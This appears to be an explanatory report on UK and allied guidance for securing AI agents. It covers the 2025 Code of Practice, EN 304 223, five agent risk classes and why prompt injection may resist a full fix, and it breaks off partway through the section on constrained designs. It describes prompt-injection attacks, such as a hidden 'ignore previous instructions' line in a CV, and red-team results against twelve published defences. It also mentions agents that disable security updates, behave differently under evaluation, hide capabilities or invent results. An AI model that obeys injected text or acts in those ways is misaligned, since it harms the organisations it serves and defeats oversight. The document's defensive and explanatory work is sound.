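# UK cyber security guidance for AI agents

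## AI agents, the NCSC and the documents it has issued

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using outside tools, without a person approving every step. Organisations use agents to sort customer enquiries, handle purchasing, install software updates and write code. Because an agent acts on real systems, an error or a successful attack can do harm before anyone checks what it is doing.

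The United Kingdom has no law specifically on the cyber security of AI agents. It relies on guidance, mostly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's technical authority on cyber security, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The older documents, which date back to 2023, cover AI systems of every kind. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 became the basis of a European standard, and guidance specifically for agents followed in 2026.

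### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The input text is called the prompt. With a chatbot, the model's reply appears on a screen and a person decides what to do with it. The reply may contain a wrong bank account number, but nobody loses money until someone uses that number to make a payment.

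An agent can use the same model, but the output goes somewhere different. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from a stationery supplier if it matches the order. The program around the model, which developers usually call the agent framework, puts together a prompt containing the manager's request, standing instructions from the developer and a description of each available tool. A tool is an outside function that the agent can call. This agent's tools are a mailbox search, an order database and a payment system.

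The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox search and gives the supplier's name as the search term. The framework recognises it, runs the search and adds the result, an email containing the invoice, to the end of the prompt. It then runs the model again on the longer prompt. The second output is a call to the order database, and the framework adds the order to the prompt in the same way. If the amounts match, the third output is a call to the payment system. Once the payment has gone through, the model tells the manager in an ordinary sentence that the bill is paid. This output contains no tool call, so the loop stops. The model has run four times on one request from the manager, and no person checked the payment before it left the account.

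The model only produces text, and conventional software acts on that text to access the mailbox or the bank. A developer can therefore program the framework to check each call before carrying it out, for example by refusing any payment above £500 or to an account that is not already on file. Much of the UK guidance on agents concerns limits of this kind because they work the same way whatever the model outputs.

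The loop also creates an opening for attackers, because the supplier's email went into the same prompt as the manager's request. If the email includes a line asking for the money to go to a different account, the model may act on it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the attacker's text arrives in something the model processes, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, explains that current LLMs do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. If the model's output can trigger tool calls, an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

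Working systems are often more elaborate than the invoice example. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four other agencies co-wrote, describes systems that also have a memory and planning workflows. An event such as an incoming email can start them without any request from a person, and some can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The agencies also point out that agents work towards loosely specified goals, which can cause problems even without an attacker. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart, leaving the system easier to break into.

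Some AI agents only make suggestions, while others make decisions on a business's live systems with little or no human involvement. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much independence an agent needs before they choose its security controls. An invoice agent that prepares a payment and waits for a manager to approve it still saves most of the work, and the manager has a chance to notice a wrong account number.

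### Basic security vocabulary

The UK documents assume some terms from ordinary computer security, most of them much older than AI agents.

A credential is anything that proves to a computer system who is asking for access, such as a password, a digital key or a logged-in session. The invoice agent needs credentials for the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, and anyone who steals one can usually do whatever the agent could do with it.

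An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules and functions through which one program uses another. When the agent pays the supplier, the framework sends a request to the bank's API instead of filling in a web page as a person would. Many of the tools that developers give to agents are APIs with a short description attached, which helps the model select one.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and only while it needs that access. Under this rule, the invoice agent could search the folder where invoices arrive but not the chief executive's inbox, and it would lose access to the payment system when the job was done.

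A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program running inside it can reach. For example, a developer might run an agent on a separate virtual computer that holds copies of a few files and has no connection to the rest of the company's network. If the sandbox has no security flaws, the agent's mistakes should not affect anything outside it.

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, tools or actions, and the system refuses everything else. A denylist is a list of what is forbidden, and the system allows the rest. The difference matters for agents because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, which is why David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases.

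These measures are meant both to make attacks less likely and to shrink the blast radius, security staff's term for everything an agent could damage or disclose if it failed or someone took it over. The invoice agent's blast radius includes the company's bank balance unless somebody has set a payment limit.

### Who issues the guidance

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. It publishes technical advice for audiences from families to government departments, and helps organisations deal with serious cyber attacks. DSIT is the government department in charge of technology policy and can propose legislation to Parliament. The two have worked closely on AI security. DSIT published the 2025 code of practice, NCSC officials helped review the guide that goes with it, and the NCSC has led on advice about agents.

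Neither the NCSC nor DSIT can fine an organisation for ignoring this guidance. The NCSC is an adviser, not a regulator. DSIT describes its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as voluntary, and the word "shall" in it marks a requirement only for those who choose to adopt the code. Other laws still apply. DSIT reminds organisations that they may have data protection obligations when an AI system uses personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, can issue fines. An organisation whose agent leaked customer records could therefore be fined for breaking data protection law, but not for departing from the NCSC's or DSIT's recommendations on agents.

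The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a not-for-profit body based in France with more than 900 member organisations. The European Union recognises it as one of three official European standards organisations, but it is not an EU agency, and British companies and officials take part in its work. Its standards are voluntary too, unless a law or contract requires someone to follow them.

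### The documents in date order

In November 2023 the NCSC published its *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (the 2023 Guidelines), which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover AI systems in general and are meant to help developers build in security from the design stage onwards.

DSIT's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (the Code) followed on 31 January 2025. It builds on the 2023 Guidelines and sets baseline security requirements for organisations that develop and deploy AI systems. DSIT had consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and many respondents wanted more help putting the principles into practice. DSIT therefore commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write an Implementation Guide, which came out on the same day as the Code and gives examples of how to meet each provision. Sotiropoulos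 was also co-leading the software security community OWASP's widely used list of the ten main security risks in LLM applications.

DSIT always intended the Code to become an international standard, and it did so in two stages. ETSI first completed a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025 and announced it on 23 April, describing it as 13 principles that expand into 72 more detailed ones. A technical specification is quicker to approve because the responsible ETSI committee can do so by itself. The second stage was a European Standard, which needs wider approval involving national standards bodies. For this text, that procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

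The outcome was EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025 and published the same month. Some news reports date the standard to January because ETSI's press release did not appear until 14 January 2026. The standard has the same purpose as the Code but a higher status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. ETSI also has a companion guide with examples (TR 104 128), which grew out of DSIT's Implementation Guide, and a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms (TS 104 216).

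Although the standard is recent, ETSI did not write it with agents particularly in mind. Its list of defined terms does not include "agent". It defines an AI system by outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and a payment or a deleted file fits only loosely under any of those. Several provisions clearly apply to agents, including one on the permissions an AI system holds on other systems, but readers have to work out how to apply them to software that runs in a loop and chooses its own next step.

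On 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted the European Standard, the NCSC published David C's article on prompt injection. It addressed security professionals who had assumed that prompt injection was a variant of SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Developers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have one. The article is a signed blog post written in the first person, so it has less formal standing than the Code or the ETSI standard, but it ties its practical advice to TS 104 223.

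The first of the agent-specific documents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the joint guidance), came out on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's NCSC. It is meant to help governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry understand and reduce the risks of agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend managing agents within an organisation's existing security arrangements, not as a separate discipline.

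Two weeks later, on 15 May, the NCSC published *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a short summary of the joint guidance for anyone who designs, deploys or runs agents. The trade publication New Business reprinted it. The summary advises starting with small pilots and refers readers to EN 304 223 for baseline requirements. ETSI's definitions leave somewhat open whether the standard covers agentic systems, but the NCSC states that the baseline requirements apply to them.

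The most recent of these documents is "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI" (the interim advice), which the NCSC published as a blog post on 20 August 2026. It followed several incidents in which AI models and agents took unauthorised actions, and the *Cyber roundup* from the accountancy body ICAEW places it directly after an incident report by the government's AI Security Institute. The interim advice is meant to help organisations that are building environments where agents will have significant autonomy. In May the NCSC was writing for a different readership, and its main message was to keep agents to minor tasks. It has not withdrawn the May advice, but the August text is more useful to a company that has already decided to give agents more than minor tasks.

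Turner reports that the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance that will replace the interim advice, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. A further NCSC article, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November, covers defence against attackers who use agents and does not replace the August advice. The interim advice therefore remains current for organisations securing their own agents, supported by the joint guidance and the ETSI standard.

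## What the 2025 Code of Practice requires, and of whom

EN 304 223, the standard the NCSC recommends for baseline requirements on agents, takes nearly all its wording from DSIT's 2025 Code. The Code is therefore the best place to see what UK guidance expects of anyone who builds or runs an AI system.

Neither DSIT nor ETSI defines "baseline", but both use it for a minimum that applies to AI systems of every kind, from a fraud detector to a customer service chatbot. An organisation with a riskier system would need to do more. DSIT also treats the Code as an addendum to its separate code of practice for software, so an AI system also needs ordinary software security. Provision 3.4 includes a warning that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk even after organisations have applied their controls.

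### From the 2023 Guidelines to the Code

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* contain 17 short guidelines, grouped into four stages in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They cover topics such as staff awareness, supply chains, incident management and monitoring. Each one describes good practice as though the reader already follows it, in sentences such as "You know where your assets reside". The sentences are not numbered and the NCSC does not separate requirements from recommendations, so it is hard for an organisation to show a customer or an auditor which ones it has met.

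The 2023 Guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and release it under their own name. The NCSC reasoned that users can rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks, so providers should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should explain the risk to users and advise them on using the system securely. The NCSC acknowledged that this simple division between provider and user was becoming uncommon, because many providers were building on other companies' models and data.

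DSIT kept most of these topics, split responsibility between more parties and added a fifth phase for the end of a system's life. The resulting code has 13 principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Designing for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing |
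| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models |

The Code makes human responsibility a separate principle, whereas the 2023 Guidelines only mention oversight in a list of design considerations. The Code also omits some earlier advice, such as the NCSC's statement that providers should give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

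Of the Code's 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. Every provision on supply chains and on disposal has a "shall", but only one of the five on human responsibility and one of the four on monitoring do. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement in the Code and still have done fairly little about human oversight or monitoring, which both matter a great deal for software that acts by itself.

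### Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians

DSIT assigns duties by what an organisation does, regardless of its type. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator is responsible for embedding or deploying a model and system in its infrastructure. The term also covers businesses that do this for others under contract. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data that a model or system needs to function. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, a company that trains its own model and uses it internally is both a Developer and a System Operator.

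Two other groups mostly benefit from the Code and have few duties under it. End-users are the employees and UK consumers who use an AI system. Affected Entities are people and technologies that do not necessarily interact with the system. DSIT's definition of this group refers to those "not directly affected" by AI systems. Read literally, this excludes a person who never used an agent but lost money because of its mistake. The wording is probably a drafting error, but ETSI kept it.

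The Code does not cover academics who build AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them. DSIT notes that some of the Developer provisions apply less to systems involving open-source models.

### A council, a contractor and a model company

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* uses the example of a local council that develops a chatbot to give guidance on planning applications and handle them. The chatbot uses another company's model through an API. Suppose that the council then builds an agent that reads each application, looks up the local planning rules, updates the case file and emails the applicant, and that it pays a contractor to deploy and run the agent.

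The model company is a Developer because it created the model. Before release, it has to test the model as part of a security assessment (9.1). It must also protect its API against attack (6.2), provide security updates where possible (11.1), and report any threats it cannot resolve (3.2).

The council is a Developer too, because the definition covers creating an AI system even without training a model. Before building the agent, it must document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks involved (2.1). It has to assess the company's model as an external component (2.4), keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts (2.3), and test the agent before handing it over (9.1). The council is also a Data Custodian because it controls access to its planning records.

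The contractor is a System Operator, so it must test the agent before deploying it, with the council's support (9.2), and log what the system and its users do (12.1). Its disaster recovery plans must account for attacks on AI systems (5.3). It must also explain to End-users how the agent will use their data (10.1) and warn them before it updates the model (7.4). The End-users include planning officers who work with the agent and any residents who use it directly.

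A council that hires a contractor may still be a System Operator. If the agent runs on the council's network and the council still decides how to deploy it, the council probably has both sets of duties. The Code is somewhat open to interpretation on this point, so the council would do better to settle it in the contract than after an incident.

Developers and System Operators share several important duties. Both must ensure that the system can withstand attacks (2.2), that its permissions go no further than its functions require (2.6), and that there is a tested plan for incidents (6.5). For example, the council might ask for full access to the case files because that is quicker to set up, and the contractor might create the account. The agent could then delete a hundred applications. Neither party would have met provision 2.6, and the Code does not specify which of them should have checked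 the permissions. Under provision 2.7, the council must carry out due diligence on the contractor and should ensure that it follows the Code. Sotiropoulos suggests asking providers for evidence that they comply. A contract would be more useful if it also named the person who approves each permission.

If the council bought its API access through a reseller, the reseller would probably have no duties under the Code. DSIT considers it unlikely that organisations are in scope if they sell models or components but don't develop or deploy them, although its codes on software and on cyber governance probably apply to them. However, a company that trains a model and then sells access to it is still a Developer.

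Agents also depend on companies that supply their tools, a group the Code does not define. For example, the planning agent might use an outside mapping service. The mapping company neither created the agent nor deploys it. It might count as a Data Custodian, because it controls the integrity of data that the agent needs, but a company whose tool only sends emails would not. The duty to check such tools therefore falls on the council and the contractor, mainly through the provision on external components (2.4).

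### How well the Code's text fits agents

In its introduction to the Code, DSIT gives indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security code, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. Provision 3.1, on threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), lists three AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data; model inversion, which recovers sensitive information about that data from the model's outputs; and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was part of it. All three concern training data, whereas the planning agent is most obviously vulnerable to an instruction hidden in an application form.

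Provision 2.2 requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". The glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes a malicious sentence in a form. But the provision gives no method for meeting this requirement, and the NCSC's David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection.

The phrase "least privilege" appears only once, in provision 6.3, which covers the separate environments where Developers build and tune models, not a finished agent with access to a mailbox. Provision 2.6 applies much the same idea to permissions on other systems without using the term. In 2023 the NCSC more directly advised providers to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger, such as amending files. Restrictions on actions can be finer than permissions. For example, the planning agent needs permission to send emails,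 but a restriction on its actions could also limit it to one email per applicant. An organisation could read 2.6 as including such limits, but the wording does not require it to.

Provision 2.5 fits agents badly too. It makes Data Custodians responsible for checking that a system's use suits the sensitivity of the data "it was trained on". The council's agent reads planning records through its tools while it works, but was not trained on them, so the general duty to protect sensitive data (5.4) has to cover that access instead.

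Sotiropoulos's Implementation Guide is the document that discusses agents explicitly. It defines "agentic systems" as AI systems that can initiate and carry out actions autonomously, and "excessive agency" as the ability to act beyond a system's intended scope. In the comments on provision 2.6, Sotiropoulos calls for "extreme care" in giving agentic systems accounts and access, because their actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may be able to direct them. The guide's four main scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud detection model, a company that sells access to a large model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access one. None of these is an agent as such, and the advice on agents comes in passing, when the chatbot gains the ability to book appointments or order office supplies. Organisations can also meet the Code in ways that the guide does not mention.

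Ten provisions nevertheless apply to agents in a fairly direct way.

| Provision | Who | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Developers and System Operators | Shall | Withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and failures |
| 2.6 | Developers and System Operators | Shall | Permissions on other systems |
| 3.1.2 | Developers | Shall | Risks from model functions that the system does not need |
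| 4.1 | Developers and/or System Operators | Should | Capabilities for human oversight |
| 4.2 | Developers | Should | Outputs that people can easily assess |
| 4.3 | Developers and/or System Operators | Shall, if oversight is a risk control | Technical measures to support oversight |
| 6.1 | Developers and System Operators | Shall | Access controls for APIs, models and data |
| 8.3 | Developers | Should | A log of changes to system prompts and configuration |
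| 12.1 | System Operators | Shall | Logs of system and user actions |
| 12.2 | System Operators | Should | Analysing logs for unexpected behaviour |

Provision 8.3 matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, usually sits alongside its tool descriptions. Someone who edits one of those descriptions can change which tool the agent picks, and without a log, investigators may fail to connect that edit to an unexpected payment a week later.

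Provision 3.1.1 requires organisations to repeat their threat modelling and risk management whenever they introduce or change a setting or configuration option. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a company that rates indirect prompt injection as a low risk for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. If the company later connects the chatbot to email, a malicious document could make it send information outside the company. A company that follows 3.1.1 would revise its rating before connecting the chatbot.

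### What ETSI changed

ETSI kept the substance of the provisions. It renumbered them, so that 2.6 became 5.1.2-6, and replaced some words to meet its drafting rules. Its definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes little sense in a European Standard. An organisation that already follows the Code should have very little new to do.

Most of the differences are in the surrounding text. The most useful one for agents is that EN 304 223 defines a System Operator to include an organisation responsible for a system's "ongoing maintenance". If the council had deployed the planning agent itself and brought in the contractor a year later to maintain it, the contractor could have argued that it was not a System Operator under the Code because it had neither embedded nor deployed the agent, an argument that is much harder to make under EN 304 223.

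ETSI also dropped DSIT's table of example organisations, which included the explicit exemption for firms that only sell models. These firms are probably still exempt, because they do not meet the definition of a Developer or a System Operator. ETSI added notes relating these roles to the EU's AI Act, under which Developers can be "providers" and System Operators can be "deployers". The notes help companies that do business in the EU, but they do not make a British council subject to EU law.

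The ETSI standard is, if anything, slightly less explicit about agents than the Code. DSIT defines AI as systems that can operate "with varying levels of autonomy", but ETSI's list of terms has no such phrase. The list refers to actions only in a note to the definition of "prediction", as something that may follow a prediction.

ETSI simplified one thing when it turned its technical specification, TS 104 223, into a European Standard, EN 304 223. TS 104 223 listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including a beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and a software toolkit from Nvidia. EN 304 223 still refers to most of these documents, but only as background that is not needed for conformance. In January 2025, DSIT committed to updating the Code and the Implementation Guide to match the ETSI versions.

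### Five classes of risk

The joint guidance of May 2026 starts from the ways agents go wrong, whereas the Code follows the stages of a system's life. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies group the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario. They do not estimate how common any of the failures are.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's full access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The activity logs look normal because every action comes from the agent's own account. Security specialists call a trusted program misused this way a confused deputy. The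 agencies also class stolen credentials as a privilege risk.

Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation puts the system together. In an example from the joint guidance, a customer support agent relies on permission checks that the system ran only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent keeps acting on those old approvals and makes account changes that should have needed a fresh check. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

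An agent can also do harm by pursuing its task in a way that nobody intended, which the agencies class as behaviour risk. Their earlier example of an agent that switches off security updates to maximise uptime fits this class. They also warn that agents may act differently under evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or given false information. In the main scenario for this class, however, an insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. That is mostly a privilege failure, and a sign that the five classes overlap.

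Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for one another. A small flaw makes them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent then invents a result, and others accept it as true. Under these conditions, an agent picks a malicious tool that sends harmful instructions back into the group, an outcome that no single bug explains. The agencies add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives attackers a reason to describe malicious tools persuasively.

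The last class, accountability, concerns tracing the cause of an error after it happens. If several agents each play a small part in approving an incorrect payment, it may be very difficult to establish which of them caused the error. Logs can be long, repetitive and scattered across systems, and an agent may act differently on two occasions even when the prompt looks identical. Some tools also operate outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

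The Code covers some of these classes much better than others. Its provisions on permissions and access control address privilege risks, and those on external components and configuration changes address many design mistakes. It requires logs, which help with accountability, but does not mention combining the logs of several agents. For behaviour risks, provision 2.2 covers "AI system failure", but an agent that meets its target by switching off updates has arguably not failed. The closest provision on structural risks is 5.1, which requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect. The Code does not address whether one agent should trust what another tells it.

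### Whether agents need rules of their own

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage agents within existing security arrangements, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and so face many of the same threats as other IT. Their scenarios largely support this view. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage from the procurement agent, a fresh check on each request would have stopped the support agent, and the update agent should never have accepted an order from someone outside the IT team to delete logs. Security staff were applying all of these controls long before anyone deployed an agent. An organisation that treats agents as a separate subject may also end up with two sets of rules and a gap between them.

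But the same document gives good reasons to think that existing rules will not be enough. The agencies state that governance mechanisms for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents", and they describe the relevant standards as immature. The Code requires Developers and System Operators, for example, to test a system before release and deployment, on the assumption that software behaves in use much as it did in the test. If an agent can behave differently under evaluation, a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. More careful testing of the usual kind would not solve this, and the agencies call for evaluations designed specifically for agents.

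A competent reader cannot always work out the right controls from general provisions. Suppose the council's contractor reviews the planning agent's permissions at launch, finds each one necessary, and records the risks. It has met the wording of provision 2.6 but has not fixed the weakness in the support agent scenario, where the system checked permissions once and never again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fill this gap with more specific recommendations. For example, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions.

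These recommendations apply established principles to a new kind of software and do not conflict with the Code. Keeping them in a separate document makes sense because agencies can revise their own guidance much faster than ETSI can change a European Standard. For privilege and configuration risks, the existing principles seem sound, and organisations mainly need more detail on how to apply them. The case for new rules is much stronger for unintended behaviour and for groups of agents. The Code alone would give a council a sound basis for limiting what its planning agent can access, but very little guidance on connecting that agent to a housing developer's agent.

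## Prompt injection and the claim that it cannot be fully fixed

An organisation could meet all the Code's provisions on permissions and still run an agent that acts on an instruction hidden in a document. A lot of UK advice on agents depends on David C's claim that this problem may never be fully fixed. If it can't be, organisations have to keep limits on their agents, rather than wait for a fix and then give them wide powers.

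### Hidden text in a CV

David C's example is a recruitment system in which a developer writes an instruction asking an LLM to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and the program places each candidate's CV after that instruction. One candidate's CV includes a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that candidates can hide such lines in white or very small type, so recruiters may never notice them. A program that extracts the text from the file will usually discard the colour and size, so the model receives the line as ordinary words.

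The model therefore receives one continuous text containing the employer's request, the candidate's work history and the candidate's instruction to approve the CV. If the model follows that instruction, the candidate gets an interview without needing a password or breaking into anything.

A system that only produces scores can do limited harm, but the danger grows as it gains tools. If the recruitment system can also send email, an attacker might use the hidden line to tell it to forward the other candidates' CVs to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

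### Why SQL injection has a cure

Many websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a recruitment site has a search box for surnames, and a careless developer builds each command by joining "find the records where the surname is" to whatever the visitor types. Typing "Patel" returns the records of people with that surname, but a visitor who adds a fragment of SQL after the surname can change the command itself, because the database processes the joined text as a whole, without separating the visitor's part from the developer's. The changed command might retrieve every record on the site, or alter them.

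A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database the command first, with a gap where the surname will go. The database works out the command's structure, which is one search for one value in one column, before the program supplies the surname. If the visitor has typed SQL, the database searches for that text as a surname and finds no match.

This works without anyone having to recognise the malicious input, and the search box is as useful as before. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the same pattern in the fixes for other attacks that confuse data with commands, and sum it up as "detection lost and structure won". The fix spread slowly, though. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than ten years after it was first described, because so many websites had been built without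 protection. Developers are now adding generative AI to most kinds of application, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

### The argument and its premises

David C argues against expecting an equivalent cure because of how LLMs work. An LLM only ever predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so it enforces no boundary between them. Developers can therefore make prompt injection less likely or less harmful, but cannot remove it, and should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

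The point about tokens is accurate, but it does not determine what a model can learn. Developers train models to prioritise the user's instructions over apparent instructions in retrieved text, and newer models seem to resist attacks better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with no added defence on 949 attack cases each. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5, though the paper warns that stronger attacks might still have worked on GPT-5.5. A next-token predictor can evidently behave, most of the time, as if it distinguished a user's request from a stranger's.

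The training does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. An operating system stops a program that lacks permission from opening a file, however the program words its request, but nothing inside an LLM works like that. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models do not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one.

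A perfect separation would not be enough either, for a reason David C does not discuss. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is part of the content. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. Handling it correctly therefore depends on who has the authority to request what. A surname in a search box should never act as a command, but people often use agents because they want incoming text to affect what happens next.

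David C writes in most of the article that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, but in the passage on deputies that the risk "can't be mitigated". The cautious version is easier to defend. Without a built-in boundary, today's models come with no guarantee against prompt injection, but this does not prove that nobody could design a different kind of model with such a boundary. Narisetty and colleagues add that some defences inside the model do hold off ordinary attacks, even without a guarantee. An organisation choosing an agent now would make much the same decisions under either version.

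The deputy in the last step is a confused deputy, like the procurement agent in the joint guidance. In ordinary software, the developer can fix the problem. For example, a backup program that can read every file might check an employee's own permissions before copying the salary file. This works because each request is linked to the employee who made it. In the recruitment system, the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line arrive in the same text, with nothing that reliably shows who wrote which. David C therefore calls a model inherently confusable, and the article recommends focusing on what the deputy can do.

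### Attacks on twelve published defences

Researchers have tried several ways to make models separate instructions from data, such as detecting injections, training models to ignore them and marking which text is data. David C describes these as attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that does not have it, and links to a study that tested how well they work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their originally reported tests. Those tests mainly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued that a real attacker would study the defence and adapt.

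Their attacks all worked in a loop, proposing a text, observing the system's response, scoring the result and revising the text. In some tests a second model learned from the scores or produced variations of the most promising texts. In others a program used the target model's internal values to improve the attack. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 people. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

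| Approach | Defence | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
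| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Two of the 12 are defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is trying to misuse the model, so their results are less relevant to an agent reading a stranger's CV. The rates can't be compared across defences because the researchers kept to each defence's original test. Even so, the defences did much worse than in earlier results, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

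The study shows what a skilled and well-funded attacker can do. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The study does not measure how often such people attack recruitment software. A candidate who copies a trick from a website is much less capable, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attempts.

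Later models are harder to attack, but participants in a public competition still found weaknesses in all 13 leading models they attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

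Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, and anyone can send a company 200 emails. Real attempts are not independent, but measured success rates also rise steeply with repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, found that a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In June, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Resistance is improving, but an organisation cannot assume that a result from a coding tool applies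 to an agent that operates a web browser.

### Designs that constrain the system around the model

The other approach is to assume that an attacker can fool the model and build the rest of the system accordingly. The NCSC article names CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, as one of the first major designs of this kind.

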